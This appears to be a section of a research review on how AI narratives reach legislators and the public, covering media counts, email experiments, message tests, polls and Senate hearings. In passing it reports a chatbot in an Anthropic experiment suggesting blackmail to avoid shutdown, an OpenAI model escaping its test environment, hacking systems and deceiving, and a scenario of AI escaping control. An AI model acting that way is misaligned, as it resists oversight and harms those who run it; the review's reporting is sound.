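Suppose that researchers count posts about AI by the public and by members of a legislature over eight weeks. The numbers here are invented.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public posts (thousands) | 30 | 30 | 50 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Legislators' posts | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

Each surge in public posts comes two weeks before a smaller one among legislators. Real data are noisier, and a busy week often follows another busy week anyway. A method called vector autoregression allows for this by predicting each group's posts from its own past posts as well as the other group's. With two weeks of history, the equation for legislators is

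L(t) = a + b₁L(t−1) + b₂L(t−2) + c₁P(t−1) + c₂P(t−2) + error

where L(t) is the number of legislators' posts in week t and P(t) is the number of public posts in thousands. The invented data fit exactly if c₂ is 0.2 and everything else is zero, which means one legislator's post for every 5,000 public posts two weeks earlier. A second equation predicts the public's posts. If the public's past helps to predict the legislators' posts, but not the other way round, researchers say that the public leads.

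The public can post about an issue before legislators do without influencing them. Suppose a company released a powerful new model in week 3. People posted about it the same day, while legislators' offices took two weeks to research and approve a statement. Legislators would have posted just as much if the public had stayed silent, but the table would look the same as if the public had influenced them. Expectations can also reverse the apparent order, as when campaigners post about a hearing before it takes place. To rule out such explanations, researchers need something that changes what the public says without affecting legislators in any other way. If they can't find one, they can run an experiment in which they choose who receives which message.

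### News and federal documents before ChatGPT

*Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), was an early large count. The researchers searched 7.9 million articles from 325 American news sources between 2012 and 2020. About 125,000 mentioned AI, and the researchers used keywords to find four frames among them.

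| Frame | How it presents AI | Occurrences, 2012–2020 | Occurrences in 2020 | Peak as a share of AI articles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competition | A race between countries or companies | 1,702 | 728 | 2015 |
| World Without Work | A replacement for human labour | 688 | 301 | 2015 |
| Economic Gold Rush | A source of enormous wealth | 670 | 337 | 2018 |
| Killer Robots | Weapons that choose their own targets | 480 | 96 | 2015 |

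Imbrie and colleagues counted four frames, none of which was specific to the caution narrative. They included "existential risk" and "threat to humanity" among the search terms for the Killer Robots frame, which was the rarest of the four by 2020. Articles that used the frames mentioned political leaders and technology executives more often than academics.

More than 95 per cent of AI articles contained none of the frames. Many of these were financial reporting, but the method probably missed frames in others, since it counted a word like "rivalry" only if it appeared within 20 characters of a mention of AI. The Competition count also includes rivalry between companies, and 380 of its 1,702 occurrences came from PR Newswire, which distributes press releases, so a good part of this "media" frame came from companies describing themselves.

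The idea of an AI race has lasted, but accepting it doesn't commit anyone to a particular policy. Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026) reported that politicians use it to justify preempting state laws and building infrastructure faster, but also to justify export controls. A rising count of race talk therefore doesn't measure support for deregulation.

*Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) examines 63 US government documents on AI from 2016 to 2020, about 2,300 pages, that the government had selected as strategically important. Innovation appeared as a frame in 59 of them, ethics in 57 and geopolitics in 37. These figures suggest that advocates of AI ethics had done very well.

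However, Schiff classed almost 96 per cent of the events cited in the documents as "traditional", such as technical advances, military developments or adoption by industry, as opposed to scandals, disasters and protests. The documents hardly mentioned biased facial recognition or wrongful arrests. They also hardly mentioned the well-known warnings about AI from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, although the codebook would have counted expert concern as traditional. They often treated ethics as a means to growth, on the reasoning that people will adopt AI sooner if they trust it.

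Schiff coded the documents alone, so we don't know how often a second coder would have agreed. Most of the documents came from executive agencies, which may write more drily than legislators talk. But 57 documents mention ethics and only ten mention a scandal, disaster or protest, and coding errors can't easily explain so large a gap. The documents used the vocabulary of critics concerned with AI's present harms but rarely mentioned the cases those critics cite.

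### Whether the public leads Congress

*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) examines whether ordinary people influence what Congress says about AI. Schiff collected 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI from 2017 to 2019, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles. Schiff used keywords to identify three frames: innovation, ethics and competition with other countries.

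When public tweeting about AI rose by one standard deviation (a typical fluctuation), Congress's tweets about AI that week were 22 per cent above their average of 6.7. Congress's effect on the public was much smaller, at about 2 per cent. A vector autoregression with two weeks of earlier data gave similar results, and the public's earlier tweets accounted for 9 to 10 per cent of the variation in Congress's attention. Coverage in the *New York Times* was also associated with more tweets from Congress, but more weakly.

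How much Congress followed the public depended on the frame. Congress tweeted 20 per cent more about innovation, 13 per cent more about ethics and 4 per cent more about competition. Schiff could not distinguish the increase for ethics from chance. He concludes that the public has no special role in drawing policymakers' attention to the ethics of AI, although many governments and companies say it should have one.

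That conclusion is reasonable for a *special* role, but it does not mean that public concern about ethics had no effect. Congress posted only about two tweets a week on ethics, so even a real increase of 13 per cent would be hard to detect. The "public" were users of the #AI hashtag, who were probably more enthusiastic about the technology than most voters, and only 5 to 8 per cent of their tweets concerned ethics.

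Meanwhile, the share of Congress's AI tweets that discussed ethics grew from almost none to about half. Someone other than the hashtag's users presumably brought the subject to Congress's attention. Academics and civil-society groups are obvious candidates, but Schiff did not track them separately.

Schiff warns against a causal reading, since outside events could have influenced both groups. The result also may not extend to other subjects, because Barberá and colleagues, whose 2019 study of 100 policy topics Schiff cites, found that the general public did not lead Congress's priorities. The tweets predate ChatGPT, so they can't show whether fear of catastrophe now spreads from voters to Congress.

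Academics wrote more newspaper opinion pieces about AI in Sweden than any other group. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) found 318 pieces from 2000 to October 2023 that mentioned AI, of which 74 were mainly about it. Academics wrote 31 of those 74, people in companies 15 and politicians 14. Three of the researchers read the pieces and recorded whether each made a central argument about short-term risks, long-term risks or neither.

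Only 11 pieces concerned long-term risk, a category that included human extinction. Academics wrote eight of these and helped to write two more, while politicians and civil-society groups wrote none. One mathematician wrote or co-wrote four of the 11, which suggests that in a small country a single professor can account for much of the published argument for caution. None of the computer scientists wrote about long-term risk, and most wrote about short-term risks such as bias.

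The Swedish and American results are compatible. Schiff measured who spoke before whom, while Bruinsma and colleagues measured who wrote most and did not test whether politicians followed. Opinion pages also favour people with expert titles, and Swedish politicians had less reason to write because the EU was drafting the main law. The Swedish study is good evidence that academics could get editors' attention, but it does not show whether any minister took their advice.

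### Cautious newspapers and hopeful parliaments

Piper and Pearman compared AI coverage by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East between January 2022 and September 2024. The morals of North American articles were more often about risk, greed and bias, and less often about progress and cooperation, than those of articles from the other regions.

North American news was more negative in general. The models rated 33 per cent of its AI articles as negative, compared with 13 to 15 per cent in other regions, but they also rated 41 per cent of its articles on other subjects as negative. Cautionary morals were 15 percentage points more common in North American AI coverage than in other regions, but the gap shrank to 5 points once Piper and Pearman adjusted for negative tone.

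The adjustment may go too far, because warning about AI is likely to make a story sound negative. The comparison with other news is more convincing. American reporters' AI stories were less negative than the rest of their work, and they should have been more negative if the reporters were especially alarmed about AI.

Parliaments sound more hopeful, at least about jobs. For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026, and used Gemini 3.1 Pro to find 5,317 that connected AI with work. Of the responses that speakers proposed, 55 per cent involved supporting or investing in AI, 22 per cent regulating or restricting it, 21 per cent training people, and only 2 per cent compensating those who lose out.

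Chueri and Törnberg checked the model more thoroughly than most researchers do. It agreed almost perfectly with a human coder on whether a speech concerned AI and work, with a kappa of 0.95 across 538 speeches. The kappa for a second coder was 0.68 on 190 speeches that included many difficult cases.

Parties differed mainly in what they thought AI would do. About nine in ten radical-left speeches with a clear view described AI as a threat to work. More than three-quarters of those from the mainstream and radical right described it as an opportunity. Parties in government were more favourable to AI than parties in opposition, even after the researchers allowed for ideology. A party's position may therefore change when it wins an election.

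Chueri and Törnberg's category includes public investment and support for firms, which many advocates of regulation also want, so the count does not show that 55 per cent of these politicians accept the acceleration narrative. It also leaves out debates that dealt only with catastrophe, because the speeches were about work.

Legislators in the United States and Canada were among those who leaned most strongly towards opportunity, although North American newspapers were the most cautionary. The two studies cover different subjects and partly different years, but together they give little reason to think that legislators simply repeat the tone of the news.

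### Members of Congress who take AGI seriously

In January 2026 a writer on LessWrong, an online forum with many readers who worry about AI, tried to find out how many members of Congress take artificial general intelligence (AGI) seriously. AGI means AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. For *What Washington Says About AGI*, the writer used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to search the web for every member's statements on AI, then used GPT-4o to score each member on belief in AGI, concern about existential risk and concern about China. On the China scale, 0 meant the member never mentioned China or thought it irrelevant, 50 meant it was one reason among several, and 100 meant it was the only one.

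Roughly 20 members of Congress appeared to take AGI seriously. The post names ten Republicans, ten Democrats and Bernie Sanders, an independent, so belief in AGI did not split along party lines. But the members most concerned about existential risk were mostly Democrats.

Believing in AGI did not always lead to caution. Seven of the members in the list worried only or mainly about losing a race with China, and six of those seven were Republicans. Nancy Mace, for instance, said that if America fell behind China, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison". An advocate who convinces a legislator that AGI is near may therefore lead them to support faster AI development.

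The scores are rough. GPT-4o often gives some probability to several scores, so the writer averaged them. The writer spot-checked some results and found at least one small error in a quotation but, unlike Chueri and Törnberg, did not compare the results with systematic human coding. Claude found no substantial quotations from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress, and their silence may mean indifference or prudence. Tokuda's place on the list is based on very limited public statements. The count is best read as a list of public positions in January 2026, which can change quickly and do not show how members will vote.

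Counting everyone who worries about AI would give a much larger but less meaningful number. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, from the Office of Rep. Dave Min, describes a House roundtable in April 2026 where one member was alarmed that federal workers might give chatbots sensitive data and another raised AI's energy use. A third, Republican John McGuire, feared that an AI system might stop American forces from taking lethal action because it judged the action immoral. None of these worries is part of the caution narrative.

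### Open letters and scenarios

Advocates can create some of the events that drive coverage. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI models. Many AI researchers and some executives signed it. Bruinsma and colleagues describe heavy media attention to human extinction after the letter. They also note that DAIR replied by calling for attention to harms that AI was already causing.

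In Sweden, though, the surge in opinion pieces began in January 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT, so the letter cannot have started it. The increase was also larger for short-term risks than for the long-term risks that worried many of the letter's supporters. ChatGPT, which millions of people could try, seems to have stimulated the debate more than the letter did.

Officials did notice a shorter statement from May 2023, in which AI scientists and company leaders called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, took a public position by quoting it in her State of the Union speech that September. But the Commission had proposed its AI Act two years before the statement was published, so the statement could not have prompted that proposal.

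*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might escape human control within a few years. The following month, the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. Vice President JD Vance then told Douthat that he had read the scenario. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause.

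Readers who wanted a pause disagreed about whether this was a success. The scenario had reached the vice president, which few policy papers do. But Vance interpreted it through the frame of a race with China, much as the Republicans on the LessWrong list did with AGI, and it didn't change his public position.

Sanders went further in September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that he announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and renewed his call for a pause on advanced AI, which is close to what the 2023 letter had asked for. He had also endorsed a declaration on AI that year, along with people as different as the conservative strategist Steve Bannon and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. The Future of Life Institute says that a one-day follow-up meeting in Washington drew more than 650 leaders and advocates.

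The 2023 letter may have made the demand familiar, but the fact that it came before the 2026 bill can't establish that Sanders would have acted differently without it. He based his case on AI company leaders' own admissions that they might lose control, and three years of new models and incidents had given him other reasons.

### Paid influencers

Advocates of caution have also started paying to reach the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes this as a change of strategy, after a decade in which donors mostly tried to persuade elite institutions. ControlAI, a British campaign group, drew just over 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with another channel drew 1.6 million, and a sponsored episode of the science show SciShow drew 1.8 million. FLI has funded 30 media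 projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month.

Trying to attract a big audience can make a video less accurate. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, told an audience of creators about his video on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did badly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", using a detail from Anthropic's paper. It then reached 10 million views.

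Supporters of rapid AI development also pay influencers, and less openly. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, a watchdog investigation from November 2026, identified more than 80 influencers on X who had probably taken money to promote articles favourable to the AI industry. Some of the articles defended chip sales to China, and others attacked "AI doomers". The campaigns also targeted Anthropic, according to Radauskas's *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics* (2026). Most of the posts did not disclose any payment. One of the exceptions disclosed payment from Build American AI, a group linked to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to Andreessen.

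Schattschneider's theory fits the safety groups better than their opponents. He expected the losing side in a conflict to appeal to outsiders, and the safety groups turned to YouTube after failing to get binding federal rules. But advocates of acceleration hired influencers even though they already had allies in the White House. They may have wanted to reach the President's supporters or feared that their own lead would not last.

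Neither campaign offers evidence that a legislator changed position because of a video or a post. View counts measure the audience, and a legislator's staff may never see a post that millions of other people do. The campaigns may also harm groups outside both camps. In the Philadelphia Inquirer article, Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit concerned with fairness and accountability in AI, said that money for the opposing camps had polarised the field when civil rights needed more attention.

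The campaigns also make future counts less reliable. A researcher who repeated Schiff's study of tweets with posts from 2026 might count paid messages as public opinion. If a company's allies paid for posts just before a vote in Congress because they knew it was coming, the public might wrongly appear to lead its representatives.

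## Experiments on legislators and the public

Experiments that randomly assign which message each person receives can show influence more clearly than counts of posts and articles. If the groups are large enough, they should be much alike at the start, so a later difference between them is probably an effect of the message. Most of the evidence comes from members of the public, who are easier to recruit than legislators.

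### Emails to 7,300 legislative offices

In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Schiff (2023) describe an experiment in which they and an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices.

They sent six versions of the email in late 2021. Some offices received a story, some received expert information, and a control group received only background on the think tank. Each type of email had either an economic frame, about technological competition, or an ethical one. According to Schiff and Schiff's account for a London School of Economics blog, one story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. The emails also invited legislators to a webinar that December.

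Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked a link to further material, or registered for or attended the webinar. Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent and stories raised it by 34 per cent (the blog gives 30). They concluded only that stories were as effective as expert information. The ethical frame was as effective as the economic one, regardless of the legislator's party.

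These percentages are relative to the control group, so the rise in percentage points is the relative rise multiplied by the share of control offices that engaged. The paper's abstract does not give that share. The table shows the calculation for two invented values.

| Control offices engaging (invented) | With expert information | With a story | Extra offices per 1,000, expert information | Extra offices per 1,000, story |
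| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 6.4% | 6.7% | 14 | 17 |
| 20% | 25.6% | 26.8% | 56 | 68 |

At the lower rate, a think tank that replaced its standard introduction with a story would interest 17 more offices in every thousand. This gain is worthwhile because emails cost almost nothing, but more than 90 per cent of offices would still ignore the email.

The comparison with the control group may also overstate the effect of both kinds of content. The control email linked to the think tank's website, while the others offered a story or a fact sheet about AI. Some staff may have found an article about AI more interesting than a page about an organisation they had never heard of. The comparison between stories and expert information doesn't have this weakness, because both groups were offered material about AI.

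Offices in more professional legislatures, which have more staff and longer sessions, engaged more with the emails, as did offices in states with less experience of AI policy. The experiment ran about a year before the release of ChatGPT, when few legislators had heard much about AI. The same emails would probably get less engagement now that lobbyists on every side have visited legislatures.

The competition frame resembles part of the acceleration narrative, and the ethical frame resembles the case that present-harm critics make. The experiment therefore suggests that present-harm critics had no trouble interesting state legislators in their subject in 2021. Neither frame resembles the caution narrative, so the experiment didn't test how those legislators would have reacted to a warning of extinction.

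### Why a click is not a vote

On the blog, Schiff and Schiff call stories "at least as persuasive" as expert information, but they did not measure legislators' opinions, so they cannot know whether either persuaded anyone. The person who clicked may have been an assistant, and a legislator who opposed AI regulation had as much reason to read the material as one who supported it. Of the four levels of influence, a click shows attention and attending the webinar comes closer to access, but neither shows a position or a decision.

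Experiments on other subjects suggest that stories can attract legislators' attention without winning their agreement, so email clicks may be a poor measure of persuasion. Penn State researchers ran five trials with lawmakers who were already active on substance use, sending between 5,946 and 11,212 emails in each. The main result is the title of the university's summary, *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention*. But Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, found that stories could reduce state legislators' support for childcare policies.

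The political scientist Adam Zelizer used a design that comes closer to measuring legislators' positions. In the Niskanen Center interview *policymakers follow informed expertise*, he describes working for a caucus in a Southern state legislature and meeting about 75 legislators. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills and picked four at random for each legislator. This produced about 300 briefings and about 900 cases in which a legislator faced a bill without one. Zelizer could check whether legislators were more likely to support the bills he had told them about. The Niskanen Center presents the work as an optimistic account of lawmakers.

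Researchers could use this design with AI bills. They would need to interpret a positive result carefully, because Zelizer briefed legislators on behalf of colleagues they knew, and a stranger giving the same briefing might have less effect. But signing on to a bill is a public act, so it is much better evidence of influence than opening an email.

### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

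Many critics who focus on AI's present harms say that talk of extinction distracts from them. The best-known version of this argument is a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and disputes it.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the argument that extinction warnings distract from present harms into two steps. Critics must show that the warnings have effects such as more hype and investment, and then that these effects take attention from present harms. A simpler explanation for the investment is that ChatGPT impressed people. Even if the warnings did bring in money, it need not have stopped anyone from working on bias. The paper accepts that warnings could distract if they were very abstract, concerned only systems that don't exist, and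 openly played down current harms.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans, plus 1,500 from Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

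Participants then rated statements about whether AI could cause each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how much it would matter if it happened. The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third.

If the critics are right, the same headlines should have lowered the ratings of present harms. The table shows the change compared with people who read nothing.

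| Rating of present harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not comparable | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one of the six numbers is negative. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, chance alone would make three or four of them look significant, so they applied a stricter standard. Only the first result in the table clearly met it, and that result goes against the critics, because people who read about extinction became slightly *more* inclined to think AI could cause present harms. The fall of 0.42 in the second study just missed the standard. It is the best evidence for distraction in the data and deserves some weight, but the third study, which was larger, showed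 no comparable fall.

People who worry about one AI risk may see it as a reason to worry about another. *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, takes this view and cites Hoes and Gilardi's study. Short-term risks gained more ground than extinction in the Swedish opinion pages, which is also consistent with this view.

The experiment is limited because people read five headlines once and answered straight away, whereas a campaign repeats its message for years. More importantly, participants don't have to choose between risks when rating them, so they can give both bias and extinction ten out of ten. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes was careful to say that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

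A legislature has limited time for hearings, so time spent on one AI risk leaves less for others. Suppose a committee has ten days for hearings on AI, and its members worry equally about hiring software and runaway superintelligence. If they spend four days on superintelligence, at most six remain for everything else, however worried they still are about hiring. But alarm about superintelligence might be the reason the committee set aside ten days instead of three. In that case, hiring software gets more hearing time because of the alarm, even though it gets only part of the ten days.

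Hoes and Gilardi's participants did not have to divide limited time among issues, so we can't tell from their answers which of these happens. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, likewise accepts the result as evidence about individuals but leaves open the questions of institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

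Using Schiff and Schiff's method, researchers could send a briefing on extinction to a random half of legislative offices, then email all of the offices about discrimination in hiring a week later. If the briefed offices clicked on that email less often than the others, it would be evidence of distraction, while more clicks would be evidence that worries reinforce each other. Clicks would measure only attention, so to learn about decisions, researchers would have to track which hearings and bills followed.

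Until someone does this, critics should not tell the public that fear of extinction makes people care less about bias, because the best available experiment found no consistent sign that it does. They can still reasonably argue that this fear takes up officials' time.

### Messages that campaigners tested

Advocates of caution have tested their own messages, mainly to find out what would make people act. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans over two days in October 2025. Two of the researchers work at the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to demand stronger AI policy. They say so openly and believe that extinction is a real possibility.

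The researchers wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each respondent saw four randomly chosen messages at a time and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition. Each person did this 15 times, and each message appeared about 3,500 times across the survey. A message would score zero if people picked it as most likely and least likely equally often.

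Jobs was the most successful theme, and the theme of children also did very well. Weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, strongest among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Inequality, mental health and existential risk did badly. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, although it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

With only three messages per theme, one clumsy sentence can lower a whole theme's average. This happened to mental health, where people disliked a line about an AI therapist that made the speaker "doubt what's even real anymore". The existential-risk messages may have had a similar problem. The researchers also categorized AI that helps someone build a weapon capable of killing millions separately from existential risk, though both are part of the caution narrative. People therefore disliked the part of that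 narrative about extinction, not every kind of catastrophe.

This method can only rank messages against each other. Without a control group, it can't show how many of the 18, if any, would move people to act. Respondents also predicted their own behaviour, and people sign fewer petitions than they expect to. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the threat to them as a political issue, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. This suggests that a strategy relying on jobs to mobilise voters may struggle.

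Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about jobs and children will lead to rules on testing, audits and liability, which would also help prevent catastrophe. They admit that it might lead only to age limits on chatbots. They say extinction arguments fail because people avoid thinking about death, but this is also a guess, since they had no experiment on AI to support it. It seems to conflict with campaigners' reports of more success with extinction arguments in private meetings with politicians, who presumably dislike thinking about death as much as other people do.

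A later set of focus groups suggests a different explanation, that people found the warnings implausible. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played scripts to conservative and liberal men and women, who used dials to register their reactions. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

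Between the two rounds, details emerged of an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked other systems and acted deceptively. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Future dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in the first round now seemed believable.

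Engagious attributes the change to the incident and may be right, but it did not assign the scripts at random. The second script also included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising. The participants may have differed too. The next step would be to randomly assign people to one of the two scripts in the same week.

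In the first round, participants supported six specific measures whether or not they worried about future risks, although conservatives liked the measures better than "more regulation" in general. Participants didn't believe many of the promises about health, food and growth in a techno-optimist script. However, Engagious calls this the "opposition" script, so it probably doesn't make the strongest case for techno-optimism.

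### Safety or innovation in seven countries

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a survey experiment with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. In December 2025, they asked participants to choose between hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. They used a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of a proposal at once to measure how much each affects people's choices.

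Each proposal would strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation. Either governments or technology firms would write it, and it would apply either nationally or internationally, which gives eight possible proposals. Each respondent compared nine random pairs of proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, policing and war.

Respondents clearly preferred safety to innovation, by 12 percentage points, about four times their preference for governments over firms or for international over national rules. Because they chose one proposal from each pair, this means they chose about 56 per cent of the safety proposals and 44 per cent of the innovation proposals. But in about 43 per cent of pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so the aim could not affect the choice. In the remaining pairs, respondents must have chosen the safety proposal about 60 per cent of the time and the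 innovation proposal about 40 per cent.

The preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States and more modest in India. In China it was too small to distinguish from chance. Views about who should be in charge varied more:

| | Government or firms | International or national |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Britain, Germany | Government | International |
| United States | Government | No clear preference |
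| China | Government | National |
| Brazil | Firms, slightly | International |
| India, South Africa | No clear preference | International |

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that AI policy does not match what citizens want, especially in the United States, where the government has favoured innovation and markets. In their data, highly educated people with high incomes and professional or managerial jobs preferred safety less strongly than others did. Legislators and senior officials mostly come from this group, so they might lean further towards innovation than voters do, even without lobbying. This would explain only part of the mismatch, because the same group favoured government authority over firms more than others did.

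The 12 points are not evidence for the narrative of advocates of caution, because the proposals promised to protect people's safety "against AI harms", which could mean a wrongful arrest as easily as the end of humanity. The choices are also weak evidence of salience, because everyone in the experiment had to think about AI regulation nine times in a row. Trippenbach and colleagues report that people rank AI below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment when nobody prompts them. Under Culpepper's theory, a government can ignore a preference of this kind as long as voters care more about other things.

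In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, 1,007 likely voters in the United States chose mandatory safety and security standards over every alternative they saw. The poll suggests that such standards would be popular but, again, not that legislators would lose their seats for opposing them.

### The race with China

Many people in Washington believe that mentioning China wins arguments. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, who calls it "an open secret" that attaching the word "China" to anything gets it done. If so, describing AI development as a race with China would be the most useful tool for advocates of rapid development.

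Only the state legislators in Schiff and Schiff's experiment read about China in connection with AI, and they engaged no more with economic and geopolitical competition than with ethics. This is only slight evidence against Sacks's claim, because state legislators do not conduct foreign policy and the experiment measured clicks rather than the decisions Sacks was talking about.

*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, from GovAI, describes an older experiment on the public. The researchers told all participants that analysts saw an AI arms race beginning between the United States and China. Some participants then read an article arguing that America should invest heavily to stay ahead. Others read a warning that the race could cause a catastrophic war, with a quotation from either Elon Musk or Stephen Hawking.

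The call to stay ahead had little effect on people's views. The version with Musk reduced agreement that America should invest more in military AI by 27 per cent, while the version with Hawking, who spoke of using AI for the good of all people, had little effect. The two versions differed in both speaker and wording, so it is unclear which caused the difference. The result for the call to stay ahead is also hard to interpret, because even the control group had just read about an arms race. The experiment compared arguments about the race but didn't test what happens when nobody mentions it.

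In a preregistered experiment that Cheng (2026) presented at a seminar, threatening news about foreign technology made people feel less warmly towards a foreign AI system. But dislike of a rival's AI, like talk of a race, can lead people to support export controls as easily as deregulation.

Polls show that public support for an AI race is much weaker when the question sets leadership against safety. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* asked people to rate the importance of American dominance from 0 to 10, and concluded that the public broadly shared the White House's view of a race. By contrast, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that most of 2,702 registered voters chose stricter rules in April 2026, even at the risk of losing the lead to China. More Republicans favoured regulation than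 opposed it on those terms.

Five months later, a Politico poll found people less willing to accept the drawbacks of caution. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63 per cent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet respondents were split on whether to slow down and perhaps fall behind. The polls may differ because voters accept "stricter rules" more readily than "slowing down", or opinion may have changed over the summer. A pollster could test which explanation is right by giving random halves of one sample the different wordings.

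The public seems not to treat the race with China as its main concern. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in October that 64 per cent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, but slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China.

Such averages can mislead a legislator who answers mainly to one party's voters. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 54 per cent of Republicans thought it important for the United States to lead in AI, compared with 34 per cent of Democrats. Some of the conservative men in Engagious' groups worried that nothing would restrain China if America restrained itself, but most of them wanted a binding international agreement rather than no rules. That is closer to what MIRI proposes than to anything in Andreessen's manifesto.

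## Who is heard in hearings and consultations

Legislators and officials do much to decide which arguments they hear, because they pick the witnesses for hearings, the guests at private meetings and the questions in public consultations. Records of who took part are good evidence of access but weaker evidence that anyone changed a policymaker's mind.

### Six Senate hearings

In 2023 and 2024, when Democrats controlled the US Senate, a Judiciary subcommittee held six hearings titled "Oversight of AI". The hearings produced 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. Leach (2026) studied all six in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, listing each witness's affiliation and then sorting passages of testimony, mostly about three lines long, into themes.

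Leach writes that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry". Whether that is right depends on how one counts people with two affiliations. For example, Leach codes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as both academia and industry, and labels some witnesses by jobs they had left. The table sorts the 21 participants so that each appears once.

| Leach's coding | Witnesses | Number |
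| --- | --- | --- |
| Technology industry only | Altman, Montgomery, Amodei, Dally, Smith, Ahmed, Colman, Gupta | 8 |
| Technology industry and academia or ethics research | Marcus, Bengio, Mitchell | 3 |
| Formerly technology industry | Toner (now academia), Saunders | 2 |
| Academia, with no industry label | Russell, Hartzog, Jarvis, Harris | 4 |
| Media companies and their trade associations | Coffey, LeGeyt, Lynch | 3 |
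| Government | Scanlan | 1 |

Industry supplied eight of the 21 witnesses on a strict count and 13 on a generous one. Leach gives a third figure in the text, ten of sixteen, which doesn't match the table in the same paper. Thirteen of 21 is a majority, but it doesn't justify the word "overwhelmingly". Seven witnesses, a third of the total, had an academic label.

Leach coded nobody as a current member of civil society. The closest was David Evan Harris, whom the table lists as "formerly" civil society but also as an adviser to the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy.

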